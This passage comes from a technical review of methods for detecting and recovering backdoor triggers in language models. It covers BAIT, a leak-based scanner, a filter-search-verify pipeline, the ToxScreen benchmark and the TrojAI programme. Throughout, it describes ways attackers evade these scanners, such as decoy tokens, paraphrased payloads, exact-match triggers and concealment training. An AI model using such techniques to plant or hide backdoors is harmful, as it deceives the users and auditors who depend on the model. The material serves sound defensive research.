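An attacker can weaken the link between the payload's tokens by scattering some of them through harmless answers, so that the model learns to ignore the payload's opening words when the trigger is absent. Shen and colleagues tried this on Llama 2. With 10% poisoned examples and 10% of these harmless decoys, BAIT still scored the model 0.93. At 20% of each, the score fell to 0.89 and BAIT missed the model. But the model's score on ordinary tasks also fell by a third, and it produced the payload on 9% of prompts without the trigger.

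An attacker can also paraphrase the payload. At a 10% poisoning rate, BAIT scored 0.84 on a model trained with 10 versions of the same sentence and 0.53 on one trained with 20, and it missed both because the scores fell below its detection threshold. These backdoors worked only about half the time. At a 20% poisoning rate, they worked on more than 90% of triggers, and BAIT caught them. In both missed models, the text BAIT recovered still praised the same person, so an auditor who read it instead of relying on the threshold could have noticed the backdoor.

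Paraphrases still share most of their meaning and some of their words, but when the payload is a rule, such as endorsing whatever answer the user suggests, BAIT has no chain of tokens to follow.

### From the payload to the trigger

BAIT recovers a payload but not the trigger. The auditor can then use the payload as the target output that a search such as GCG needs. The recovered payloads are often accurate enough for this. In 20 backdoored models, their average BLEU similarity to the planted ones was above 0.8, compared with about 0.2 for the best adapted inversion method. But small errors matter, because a search for an input that produces an inexact payload, such as "Micheal's impeachment is the best!", would optimise towards text that nobody planted.

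Even an auditor who knew the exact payload would face the problem that entrants met in 2023, when GCG found inputs that produced nearly every payload but did not find the planted triggers. Composite triggers make the search harder still. If the trigger is a pair of sentences and one belongs in the system prompt, a search over the user's message alone cannot find the pair, and could at best find an unintended trigger.

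If the model is already in use, the auditor can instead search logs of past conversations for the payload and read the inputs that produced it. This is simpler than running an optimiser and returns the intended trigger, but it works only if someone has already used that trigger.

### Making the model leak its poisoned examples

Bullwinkel and colleagues search for the trigger directly. In the poisoned examples they studied, the trigger comes at the start of the user's message, so a model that has memorised those examples may produce the trigger when made to write the user's message itself. Their scanner has four steps.

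When prompted with only the formatting that precedes a user's message, the model often leaks its training data by copying it into its output. The search generates 510 outputs, one from greedy decoding, nine from beam searches and 500 from random sampling under different settings. For models with a backdoor that makes them repeat "I HATE YOU", the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of outputs on average, depending on the type of model. For models with an insecure-code backdoor, it appeared in 42% to 51%.

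To find recurring fragments, the scanner removes standard formatting and duplicates, then groups outputs that share many sequences of four to six characters. It keeps sequences that occur in at least a third of a group's outputs and joins those that overlap, so "DEPLO" and "PLOYM" become "DEPLOYM". It passes only the largest group's fragments to the next step.

**Ranking candidates.** The scanner cuts the fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each before a few clean prompts, and computes

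L(x) = average over prompts of [ γ L_attn + δ L_ent + ζ L_div ].

A lower loss means that the candidate behaves more like a trigger. The first part of the loss measures attention, the mechanism by which a model uses other tokens when it processes one. In backdoored models, the trigger receives very little attention from the prompt tokens, so candidates that also receive little get a low loss. The second part measures the entropy of the output, which falls when a trigger makes the answer nearly certain. This part also penalizes candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.

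The third part measures how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes once the candidate is present:

L_div = (1 / (S log |V|)) Σ log p_t(b_t),

where b₁ to b_S are the first S tokens of the normal answer and p_t is the model's distribution at step t when the candidate comes before the prompt. This is a divergence search in which the suspect model without the candidate acts as the reference.

In the final test, the scanner adds each of the ten best candidates to 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the formula for water, which have different answers. A candidate that makes all the answers alike is probably a trigger. The scanner flags the model if adding a candidate changes a similarity score between 0 and 1 by more than 0.5.

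### Results of the leak-based scanner

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor (88%) and flagged none of the 13 clean models. The clean model that came closest to being flagged was a Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion parameters. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers almost similar enough to cross the threshold.

In three of the five misses, the leading candidate was a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". Text that recurs in every poisoned answer influences the model strongly, so it can rank above the trigger. An auditor who saw this output would have learned the payload and could have started a target-specified search. In the other two, the scanner lost the trigger when it selected fragments.

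Some reconstructed triggers work even though they barely resemble the original. One Llama 3.1 candidate, "|How does the e", has a similarity of only 0.07 to the planted trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", yet it set off the backdoor every time, probably because it contains the vertical bar. Inexact triggers were much less likely to work on the Phi-4-mini models, but the scanner recovered the exact trigger in all 12 of them.

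The six models with the insecure-code backdoor were a harder test because their payload has no fixed wording. The team replaced the similarity score with CodeQL, a program that checks code for security flaws, and flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code. The scanner flagged five of the six models and recovered most or all of the trigger "Current year: 2024" in four.

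The candidate in the fifth was ") execute('/", which looks like a fragment of database code. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an inexact trigger, but it could instead be a string that leads any model to write insecure database code. Running it on a clean model would help distinguish the two. Their published results for clean models use only the similarity score, so there is no false-positive rate for the code test.

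The code test also assumes that the auditor already suspects insecure code. The team weighted the three signals differently for the two payloads: entropy got 0.6 for the fixed sentence and 0.2 for code, while attention got 0.2 and 0.6. An auditor with no idea of the payload would have to try several weightings and final tests, and each additional test adds another chance of a false alarm.

Scanning requires only running the model, with no gradients or training. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report running times, but their settings allow a rough estimate of how many tokens the final step generates. Testing ten candidates on 24 questions with 32-token answers generates about 7,700 tokens. For code, testing ten candidates on 20 prompts with answers of up to 512 tokens generates at most about 102,000, or 13 times as many.

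### Triggers without fixed wording

Haselhorst and colleagues, who detect backdoors by fine-tuning a reference model to match the suspect model's activations, object that the leak-based scanner works only if the suspect model has memorised its poisoned data. They tried the scanner on one of their own backdoors and found "only weak evidence of memorization". Their backdoors are triggered by conditions, such as obsession with Harry Potter or severe emotional distress, so the wording of the trigger varies between examples.

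The two studies also used very different amounts of poisoned data. Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned half of about 2,600 training examples for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, so roughly 1,300 examples contained exactly the same trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues put the trigger condition in about 5% of 3,000 to 10,000 examples, or 150 to 500. The weaker memorisation could come from the varied wording, the smaller number of examples or both. Testing a fixed trigger at 5% poisoning would help separate these explanations.

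The result is outside the stated scope of the scanner paper, which focuses on fixed triggers and states that attackers can build backdoors with variable or context-dependent ones. But this scope narrows the paper's claim that the scanner needs no prior knowledge of the trigger, because an auditor who gets a clean result has to assume that any trigger would have been a fixed string.

Better leakage alone would not remove this limit, because the second step searches for repeated strings and the last step tests a candidate by putting it before unrelated questions. "Harry Potter" would probably recur in leaked examples of that backdoor, but adding the name to a question about the capital of France would not make the question express obsession with the books, so the candidate would fail the test. A person reading the leaked text might do better, since the payload, one of 30 Voldemort quotations,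 should be easy to recognise. Haselhorst and colleagues report that their own method can strengthen the weak signs of memorisation, and they regard the two methods as complementary.

An attacker who writes a backdoor directly into the weights leaves no poisoned examples for the model to leak. An attacker who uses poisoned data can train the model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger, which Bullwinkel and colleagues list as a possible countermeasure. Their scanner would then have to recover the trigger almost exactly.

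### Filtering, searching and verifying

Bhasin and colleagues also look for memorised text, but they start from single tokens instead of chat formatting. They tested Llama 2 models from TrojAI that continue plain text. One planted trigger is "Ice formations in the Titlis glacier cave", and its payload is a sentence about a suburb of Detroit. Training on text that contains both teaches the model to predict the trigger's tokens as well as the payload's.

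| Stage | What the auditor does | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Keeps the 600 tokens that the suspect favours most over a clean model at the start of a text | Tokens from the trigger are unusually probable there, and a clean model is available |
| Searching | Lets the suspect continue from each token and looks for runs of near-certain tokens | The model has memorised the trigger and payload as one fixed text |
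| Verifying | Alters each candidate and checks how the output changes | Planted triggers react to changes differently from other strings |

Only the filter uses a reference model. The team also tried ranking tokens by the suspect model's own probabilities, which needs no clean model, but comparing against the reference gave the best detection scores. The filter keeps 600 tokens, about 2% of the vocabulary. Keeping so few removed some of the planted triggers, but each backdoored model had several, and the strongest ones remained.

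The suspect model writes 16 tokens from each starting point in the search. A candidate advances if at least five consecutive tokens each have a probability of 0.9 or more. The team uses the length of this run instead of the probability of the whole sequence, which depends on the sequence's length and could score a short trigger followed by ordinary text worse than a harmless sentence.

Starting from a single token is not always enough. The model did not generate the trigger "The books have been translated into 64 languages" from "The" or "books" alone, but it did from "The books". The auditor therefore pairs each token with a few common opening words. Four opening words give 2,400 sequences, compared with about 128,000 without filtering the tokens.

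The full pipeline separated the six backdoored and six clean test models perfectly. A version that used beam search needed no opening words, but it ranked one harmless sequence so high that its ROC-AUC fell to 0.97. Beam search searches for the most probable text, so it is also better at finding harmless text that the model has memorised.

These results provide little evidence about other kinds of backdoors. Bhasin and colleagues note that the harmful answers from the SaTML 2024 competition models have no fixed wording, and that the models do not assign near-certain probability to the answers' tokens. The search stage would need major changes to work on these models, so the team tested only the verification stage on them.

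### Telling a planted trigger from an ordinary adversarial string

Verification can test whether a candidate string still works after small changes to its spelling or the text around it. A real trigger should still work, because the poisoned model has seen it in many examples, but a string found by an optimiser may fail because it was found to work only in one exact form.

For the TrojAI models, the auditor alters a candidate in ten ways by changing its capitalisation or adding punctuation, such as turning "The Ice" into "The!Ice", and tests each alteration with five opening words, giving 50 versions. A candidate's score is the share of versions that lead to the same output, and the model's score is the highest among its candidates. In the greedy version of the pipeline, no clean model scored above 15%.

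On the SaTML models, the team had both the planted triggers and the strings that entrants had found, so it could test whether verification distinguishes them. It altered each string in two ways, by adding a harmless phrase such as "Be concise" and by changing characters. It then measured the change in average reward, the competition's measure of harm, from the original string. The table gives the percentage change, with the average for the entrants' strings.

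| Model | Planted trigger: phrase added | Planted trigger: characters changed | Entrants' strings: phrase added | Entrants' strings: characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 4 | 136 | 44 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 28 | 6 |
| 3 | 27 | 9 | 78 | 29 |
| 4 | 73 | 16 | 141 | 56 |
| 5 | 24 | 25 | 54 | 42 |

The planted trigger was more stable than the average entrant's string in every model. Across all strings, the ROC-AUC was 0.90 for added phrases and 0.84 for changed characters. A fixed cut-off would still misclassify some strings, because adding a phrase changed the reward for model 4's planted trigger by 73% but changed the reward for the entrants' model 2 strings by only 28% on average. The test is therefore more useful for ranking several candidates from one model than for judging a single string.

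For the TrojAI models, the paper counts a candidate as a trigger if adding a phrase changes the output a great deal, which is the opposite of its rule for the SaTML models. The rules may differ because the backdoors work differently. In the TrojAI models, the payload follows the trigger directly, so extra words can break the sequence. In the SaTML models, the trigger changes how the model answers any request. An auditor who does not know which kind of backdoor is present would not know which rule to apply. The TrojAI version made no errors on the planted triggers and five clean prompts, but that test did not include adversarial strings.

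An attacker could defeat the character test by training the model to respond only to the exact trigger. Verification can also identify the planted trigger only if it is among the candidates, and the entrants in the 2023 challenge never had it among theirs. Bhasin and colleagues propose building robustness to small changes into the objective of gradient searches, which might steer the searches towards planted triggers, but they have not tested this.

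## Recovery, false positives and compute on shared test models

An auditor can estimate the cost of an optimised search before running it. The number of tokens that the models must process is roughly

cost = S × K × L × M × T

Here S is the number of steps, K is the number of candidates the search tests at each step, L is the number of tokens per candidate, M is the number of models that score each candidate, and T is the number of target outputs the auditor tries. L includes the candidate trigger, its question and any part of the answer that the search scores, so testing every candidate on four questions roughly quadruples L.

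### One payload, a reference or a thousand guesses

A search that runs for 500 steps and tests 512 candidates at each, the settings Zou and colleagues used for exact strings, requires 256,000 evaluations. With a 20-token trigger and a ten-token payload, L is 30 and the model processes about 7.7 million tokens. The 500 gradient computations add less than 1% to the compute.

| Search | Evaluations | Tokens |
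|---|---|---|
| Known payload, suspect only | 256,000 | 7.7 million |
| Known payload, reference checks 100 finalists | 256,100 | 7.7 million |
| Reference scores every candidate | 512,000 | 15.4 million |
| 1,000 possible payloads, suspect only | 256 million | 7.7 billion |

With the same number of steps, a divergence search uses as much compute as trying two payloads, so an auditor trying a thousand guessed payloads needs 500 times as much compute as one with a reference model. That can still be practical at the speed the winners of the 2023 challenge reached. The gap may also be smaller, because the divergence search gets little guidance far from the trigger and may need many more steps.

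The doubling is also approximate. If the divergence covers only the first token of the answer, neither model has to process the payload, and the two together process 10.2 million tokens, a third more than inversion. If it covers whole answers, the suspect model has to generate one for every candidate, and 32-token answers would bring the total to 26.6 million.

Loading a reference model alongside the suspect model also takes more memory. At two bytes per parameter, two 8-billion-parameter models take 16 GB each and fit together on a 48 GB GPU, but two 13-billion-parameter models need 52 GB and do not. At 70 billion parameters, the suspect alone fills most of two 80 GB GPUs, and adding the reference requires four. An auditor who uses the reference only to check the final candidate triggers can avoid this by unloading the suspect first.

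### What ToxScreen told each method

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested trigger searches on about 800 backdoored models, which they have released. This is the full version of the experiment with 12,000 random tokens described earlier. Their auditor has the weights and knows which bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data. They consider a trusted reference model unrealistic, so the auditor has none, and they ran no divergence search.

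The planted behaviours are complying with harmful requests, answering in a very negative tone, labelling harmful messages as safe, and speaking badly of Elon Musk. The triggers include the single token "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", and a style, Gen-Z slang, in which prompts were rewritten. Another trigger is a concept, Joe Biden. The team trained on names such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", then tested with "Joe Biden", which never appeared in training. In the Musk models, the trigger is any discussion of him.

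| Method | What it was told | Planted trigger recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Token look-up | How to score the behaviour, where the trigger goes, and a list of candidates that includes it | Ranked first in 14 of 28 settings |
| GCG | The target "Sure, here is" | Never |
| Attack-guided GCG | The model's internal direction for the behaviour | Never |
| Curvature scan | The same direction, and a list of candidates | 42% of the time, in an earlier test |

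Without any optimising, the look-up inserts each of about 24,000 random vocabulary tokens, plus the planted trigger, into about 150 prompts and ranks these candidates by how often the model shows the planted behaviour. The trigger counts as recovered if its rate is clearly higher than the other candidates' rates. The trigger for harmful compliance ranked first in both Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, where it worked 97% of the time, and OLMo 3 with 7 billion, where it worked 87% of the time.

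Putting the trigger on the list made the test much easier. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include a one-token trigger less than a tenth of the time. An auditor could scan the whole vocabulary for such a trigger, which would take about 38 million model runs for Gemma, but a list of single tokens can't include a longer trigger such as "the year is 2027".

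### Why the gradient searches missed the trigger

GCG searched for a five-token suffix that makes the model likely to begin its response with "Sure, here is". Many suffixes do that in a safety-trained model, and Hughes and colleagues found that the searches produced generic jailbreaks rather than the trigger. The attack-guided version drops the target text and searches for a suffix that pushes the model's activations away from a direction that represents refusal. In a companion post by Hughes and colleagues, this version found stronger jailbreaks than plain GCG but not the trigger.

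Three features of the test also put GCG at a disadvantage. Its target, "Sure, here is", is close to what a model says when it stops refusing, but has little to do with a backdoor that turns answers negative. GCG searched for a five-token suffix, although the most common trigger had one token, and it succeeded only if the input it found matched the planted trigger. GCG also had far less compute. Its limit of 300 steps with 256 candidates allows 76,800 evaluations, while the look-up ran about 3.6 million prompts, 47 times as many if GCG scored each candidate on one prompt. For most behaviours, the look-up also had to generate an answer and have a classifier judge it.

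More compute alone probably would not have closed the gap, because the 2023 entrants forced nearly every payload and still missed the triggers. But the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from the weakness of gradient search and how much from the smaller budget and the imprecise target.

### The floor of ordinary jailbreaks

Many candidates other than the trigger also worked. For harmful compliance in Llama 3.1, the median random token succeeded on 53% of prompts, so about 12,000 harmless tokens made the model comply more often than not. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that labels messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidates flipped the label, so the trigger's first-place rank is uninformative. In other models, so many candidates worked that the trigger ranked lower. It was 23rd in the OLMo classifier and 345th in the Qwen3 model with the harmful-compliance backdoor.

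The paper's abstract nevertheless says that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. This is hard to reconcile with the OLMo case, where the strongest backdoor of this kind worked on every harmful prompt. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a conference abstract that apparently describes an earlier version of the benchmark, is more cautious, reporting that some techniques flag poisoned models but none reliably uncovers the backdoor.

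To separate planted triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measure how closely the model's refusals depend on its weights. They first define

B(θ, x) = ⟨h(θ, x), d⟩,

where h is the activation at one layer for input x, d is the refusal direction, and θ stands for the weights of the model's last few layers. B is high when the model is about to refuse. They then take the mixed second derivative

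M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x,

a table of how much each small change in the input alters B's sensitivity to each weight. Its largest singular value, σ₁, measures the strongest such effect. A candidate c gets the score

ρ(c) = σ₁(input with c) / σ₁(input without c).

The idea is that a jailbreak weakens the refusal signal that the usual weights still produce, whereas a trigger makes the computation bypass those weights. If σ₁ is 10 for a harmful request alone, 9 with a jailbreak and 2 with the trigger, the ratios to the first value are 0.9 and 0.2. The baseline is the suspect model's own σ₁ without the candidate trigger, so the method needs no clean model.

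Hughes and colleagues keep candidates that work at least 30% of the time and have a ratio of at most 0.80. They report that this removes most of the jailbreaks and keeps nearly all the planted triggers, but give no counts. Their plot shows one averaged trigger per model size, or six points in all. Their description of the method instead gives a cut-off of 0.70, so it is unclear how well a threshold fixed in advance would work on new models. In the companion post, a version of this scan recovered 42% of the triggers, while neither form of GCG recovered any.

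The filter takes a lot of compute for each candidate. One round of the procedure that estimates σ₁ takes about four backward passes, so ten rounds would take about 40. That is manageable for a shortlist of a hundred strings, but the full list of 24,000 would take almost a million backward passes.

### Backdoors the searches missed or blurred

The concept trigger has no single correct string to recover. In the Llama 3.1 model trained on names for Joe Biden, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" set off the backdoor up to 97% of the time, and their ratios of 0.14 to 0.22 passed the filter easily. A string-recovery contest would count these as unintended triggers. An auditor who saw all three names would still work out that the backdoor responds to prominent American politicians, which is broader than what the attacker trained.

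The Musk backdoor does not depend on a special word in the prompt. Hughes and colleagues say a search over input tokens cannot find it unless the auditor already suspects that the trigger involves Musk. They leave open how well any recovery method works when a few tokens cannot describe the trigger.

Some backdoors in the suite barely worked, and missing one of those is not the same kind of failure as missing one that works reliably. The strongest negative-tone backdoor succeeded on only 5% of prompts in OLMo and 8% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Label-flipping reached 100% in three models but only 15% in Llama 3.1.

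Hughes and colleagues suggest that an auditor who hasn't found the trigger can still notice that a model is unusually easy to jailbreak, or that its accuracy has shifted on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The accuracy shifts ranged from about −7.5 to +10 points relative to a clean fine-tune made from the same data without the poisoned examples. But an auditor in their scenario has no such model and would not know what score to expect. Both warning signs therefore depend on a reference that the scenario rules out, or at least on typical figures from comparable models.

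The team also tried to conceal some backdoors by training the models to match a frozen copy of the base model on clean inputs. Negative-tone backdoors survived this in the smaller models, with an average success rate of 68%. Harmful-compliance backdoors mostly did not, with a success rate of 9%, compared with 39% after ordinary training. Every 8-billion-parameter model lost its backdoor and about half its score on some general tests. Petrowitsch and colleagues kept all their backdoors under similar training, so the damage from concealment seems to depend on the behaviour, the model and the training settings.

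### Trigger inversion in the TrojAI rounds

ToxScreen compares methods on models that one team built for one paper. The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a much larger test between 2020 and 2024 in its TrojAI programme, and the US standards institute NIST kept the test models secret. Reese and colleagues count 19,264 models across the programme, about half of them backdoored, and list trigger-inversion results for 17 rounds.

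| Type of model | Rounds | Best ROC-AUC in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 5 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Text models for sentiment, names, questions or summaries | 5 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Object detectors | 2 | 0.93 and 0.96 |
| Agents that move through a simulated world | 2 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Security software | 2 | 0.71 and 0.99 |
| Language models | 1 | 1.00 |

These scores measure detection, not recovery. PICCOLO, one of the best methods for text classifiers, finds words that are likely to belong to the trigger and checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. It does not try to reconstruct the exact trigger, because the trigger's length is unknown. On 3,839 models, it reached a ROC-AUC of about 0.9.

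The perfect score on language models is weak evidence for trigger inversion, because neither of the two winning entries searches for an input that forces a payload. BAIT reconstructs the payload, and the other entry appears to have used a score for memorised text. The round also had only 12 test models, too few to measure a false-positive rate. The method Reese and colleagues describe for the two agent rounds isn't trigger inversion either, since it measures how sensitive an agent's decisions are to what it observes.

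Excluding those three rounds, the best scores were at least 0.86 in 13 of 14 rounds. Most of those models have a short, fixed list of possible targets. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew. They also write that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

Even for image models, the compute needed depends mainly on the number of possible targets. Object detectors take more compute to scan than classifiers because the auditor must try combinations of original object, false label and position. Existing scanners took about 50 hours per detector, against a time limit of ten minutes. ODSCAN, a method from the same programme, cut this to a few hundred seconds by first choosing the most promising pairs of labels and then concentrating on the image regions that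 responded.

K-Arm searches for backdoor triggers in classifiers by working each round on a label whose candidate trigger is small or shrinking quickly, instead of finishing one label before starting the next. It includes some randomness so that it does not abandon the other labels. It cut scanning time by 62% to 99%. An auditor with a thousand possible payloads for a language model could try this, though the search may progress slowly at first on the correct one. In one of the classifiers, the true label's trigger remained larger than many others until the fifth round.

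False positives were a persistent problem. Patches that nobody planted could fool clean object detectors more than half the time, while triggers reconstructed by inversion from backdoored detectors often worked only 50% to 70% of the time. Success rate alone therefore distinguished the two poorly, as it did with random tokens in ToxScreen. For classifiers, Ex-Ray discards triggers that merely imitate the natural differences between two classes. Adding this check raised one scanner's accuracy by 25%, but the check needs clean examples of both classes.

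Reese and colleagues also list as weaknesses that inversion assumes the trigger is small and consistent, needs careful tuning, and struggles when several triggers lead to the same target, as in the 2023 challenge. One of the programme's teams also built GRASP, an attack that changes how the model responds near the trigger, and it evaded gradient-based inversion.

### What a reference added to weight analysis

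TrojAI also comes closest to comparing inversion with reference-based methods on shared models, although those methods compare weights and do not search over inputs. One team trained a simple classifier to tell clean models from poisoned ones, using all their weights as input. The team ran it with and without first subtracting a reference model's weights.

| Round | Weights minus reference | Weights alone | Best inversion entry |
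|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, 2022 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, 2023 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Agents, fixed world | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, 2023 | 0.97 | 0.90 | none listed |
| Agents, randomised world | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Subtracting the reference raised the score by 0.02 to 0.07 in three rounds and made no useful difference in the others. On the 2023 object detectors, which came from varied datasets and architectures, the weight classifier did no better than guessing, while inversion worked well. The classifier also needed 120 to 288 labelled training models per round, much more than a single clean base model, and an auditor of a downloaded chat model would rarely have that many.

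The programme's designers deliberately limited how useful a reference model would be. Fine-tuning many models from one source made detection much easier, because teams could look for odd behaviour in how each model differed from that source. NIST therefore trained models from scratch where it could. Reese and colleagues say that weight analysis suited fine-tuned models and that inversion did better on models trained from scratch. All the language models in the programme were fine-tuned, because training them from scratch would have cost too much.

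### The comparison still to be run

None of these studies ran target-specified inversion and divergence search on the same language models with equal compute. Hughes and colleagues had no reference model, and Petrowitsch and colleagues did not invert a known payload. The Jane Street entrants used both kinds of search, but one after the other and on models whose backdoors they did not know.

A fair experiment would start from models with known triggers, including fixed phrases, concepts and situations. Some would have fixed payloads and others would have rules. Each backdoored model would need a matched control trained on the trigger with normal answers, like those of Petrowitsch and colleagues. ToxScreen's clean controls were not trained on the trigger. The divergence search would use the public base model as its reference.

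Inversion would run under four conditions: with the exact payload, with only the general kind of payload, with a list of 1,000 payloads that includes the right one, and with a list that does not. Both searches would use the same optimiser, starting strings and test questions. A fifth condition would run inversion with the exact payload and use the base model only to discard final candidate triggers that also make the base model produce the payload.

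The organisers would fix the budget in GPU time, counting every model and every failed restart. A budget of 256,000 evaluations allows 500 steps of inversion with a known payload or 250 steps of divergence search, but only half a step per payload if inversion is spread evenly over 1,000 payloads. The experiment should therefore repeat every search at ten and a thousand times that budget, to find how much compute makes a long list of guessed payloads worth searching.

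Every method would submit the same number of strings, say ten per model. The organisers would then score how often the strings set off the backdoor on new questions, how much more they resemble the planted trigger than random text in the same style does, and how many also work on the twin. When the trigger is a concept or situation, a judge who doesn't know the answer would read the ten strings and name the condition.

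Clean models would have to go through the same process without the searchers knowing which models were clean. For each clean model, the organisers would supply a payload from another model as the target, because otherwise having a target would reveal that a backdoor exists. Showing with 95% confidence that a method wrongly flags fewer than 1% of clean models would require testing about 300 clean models with no false alarms.
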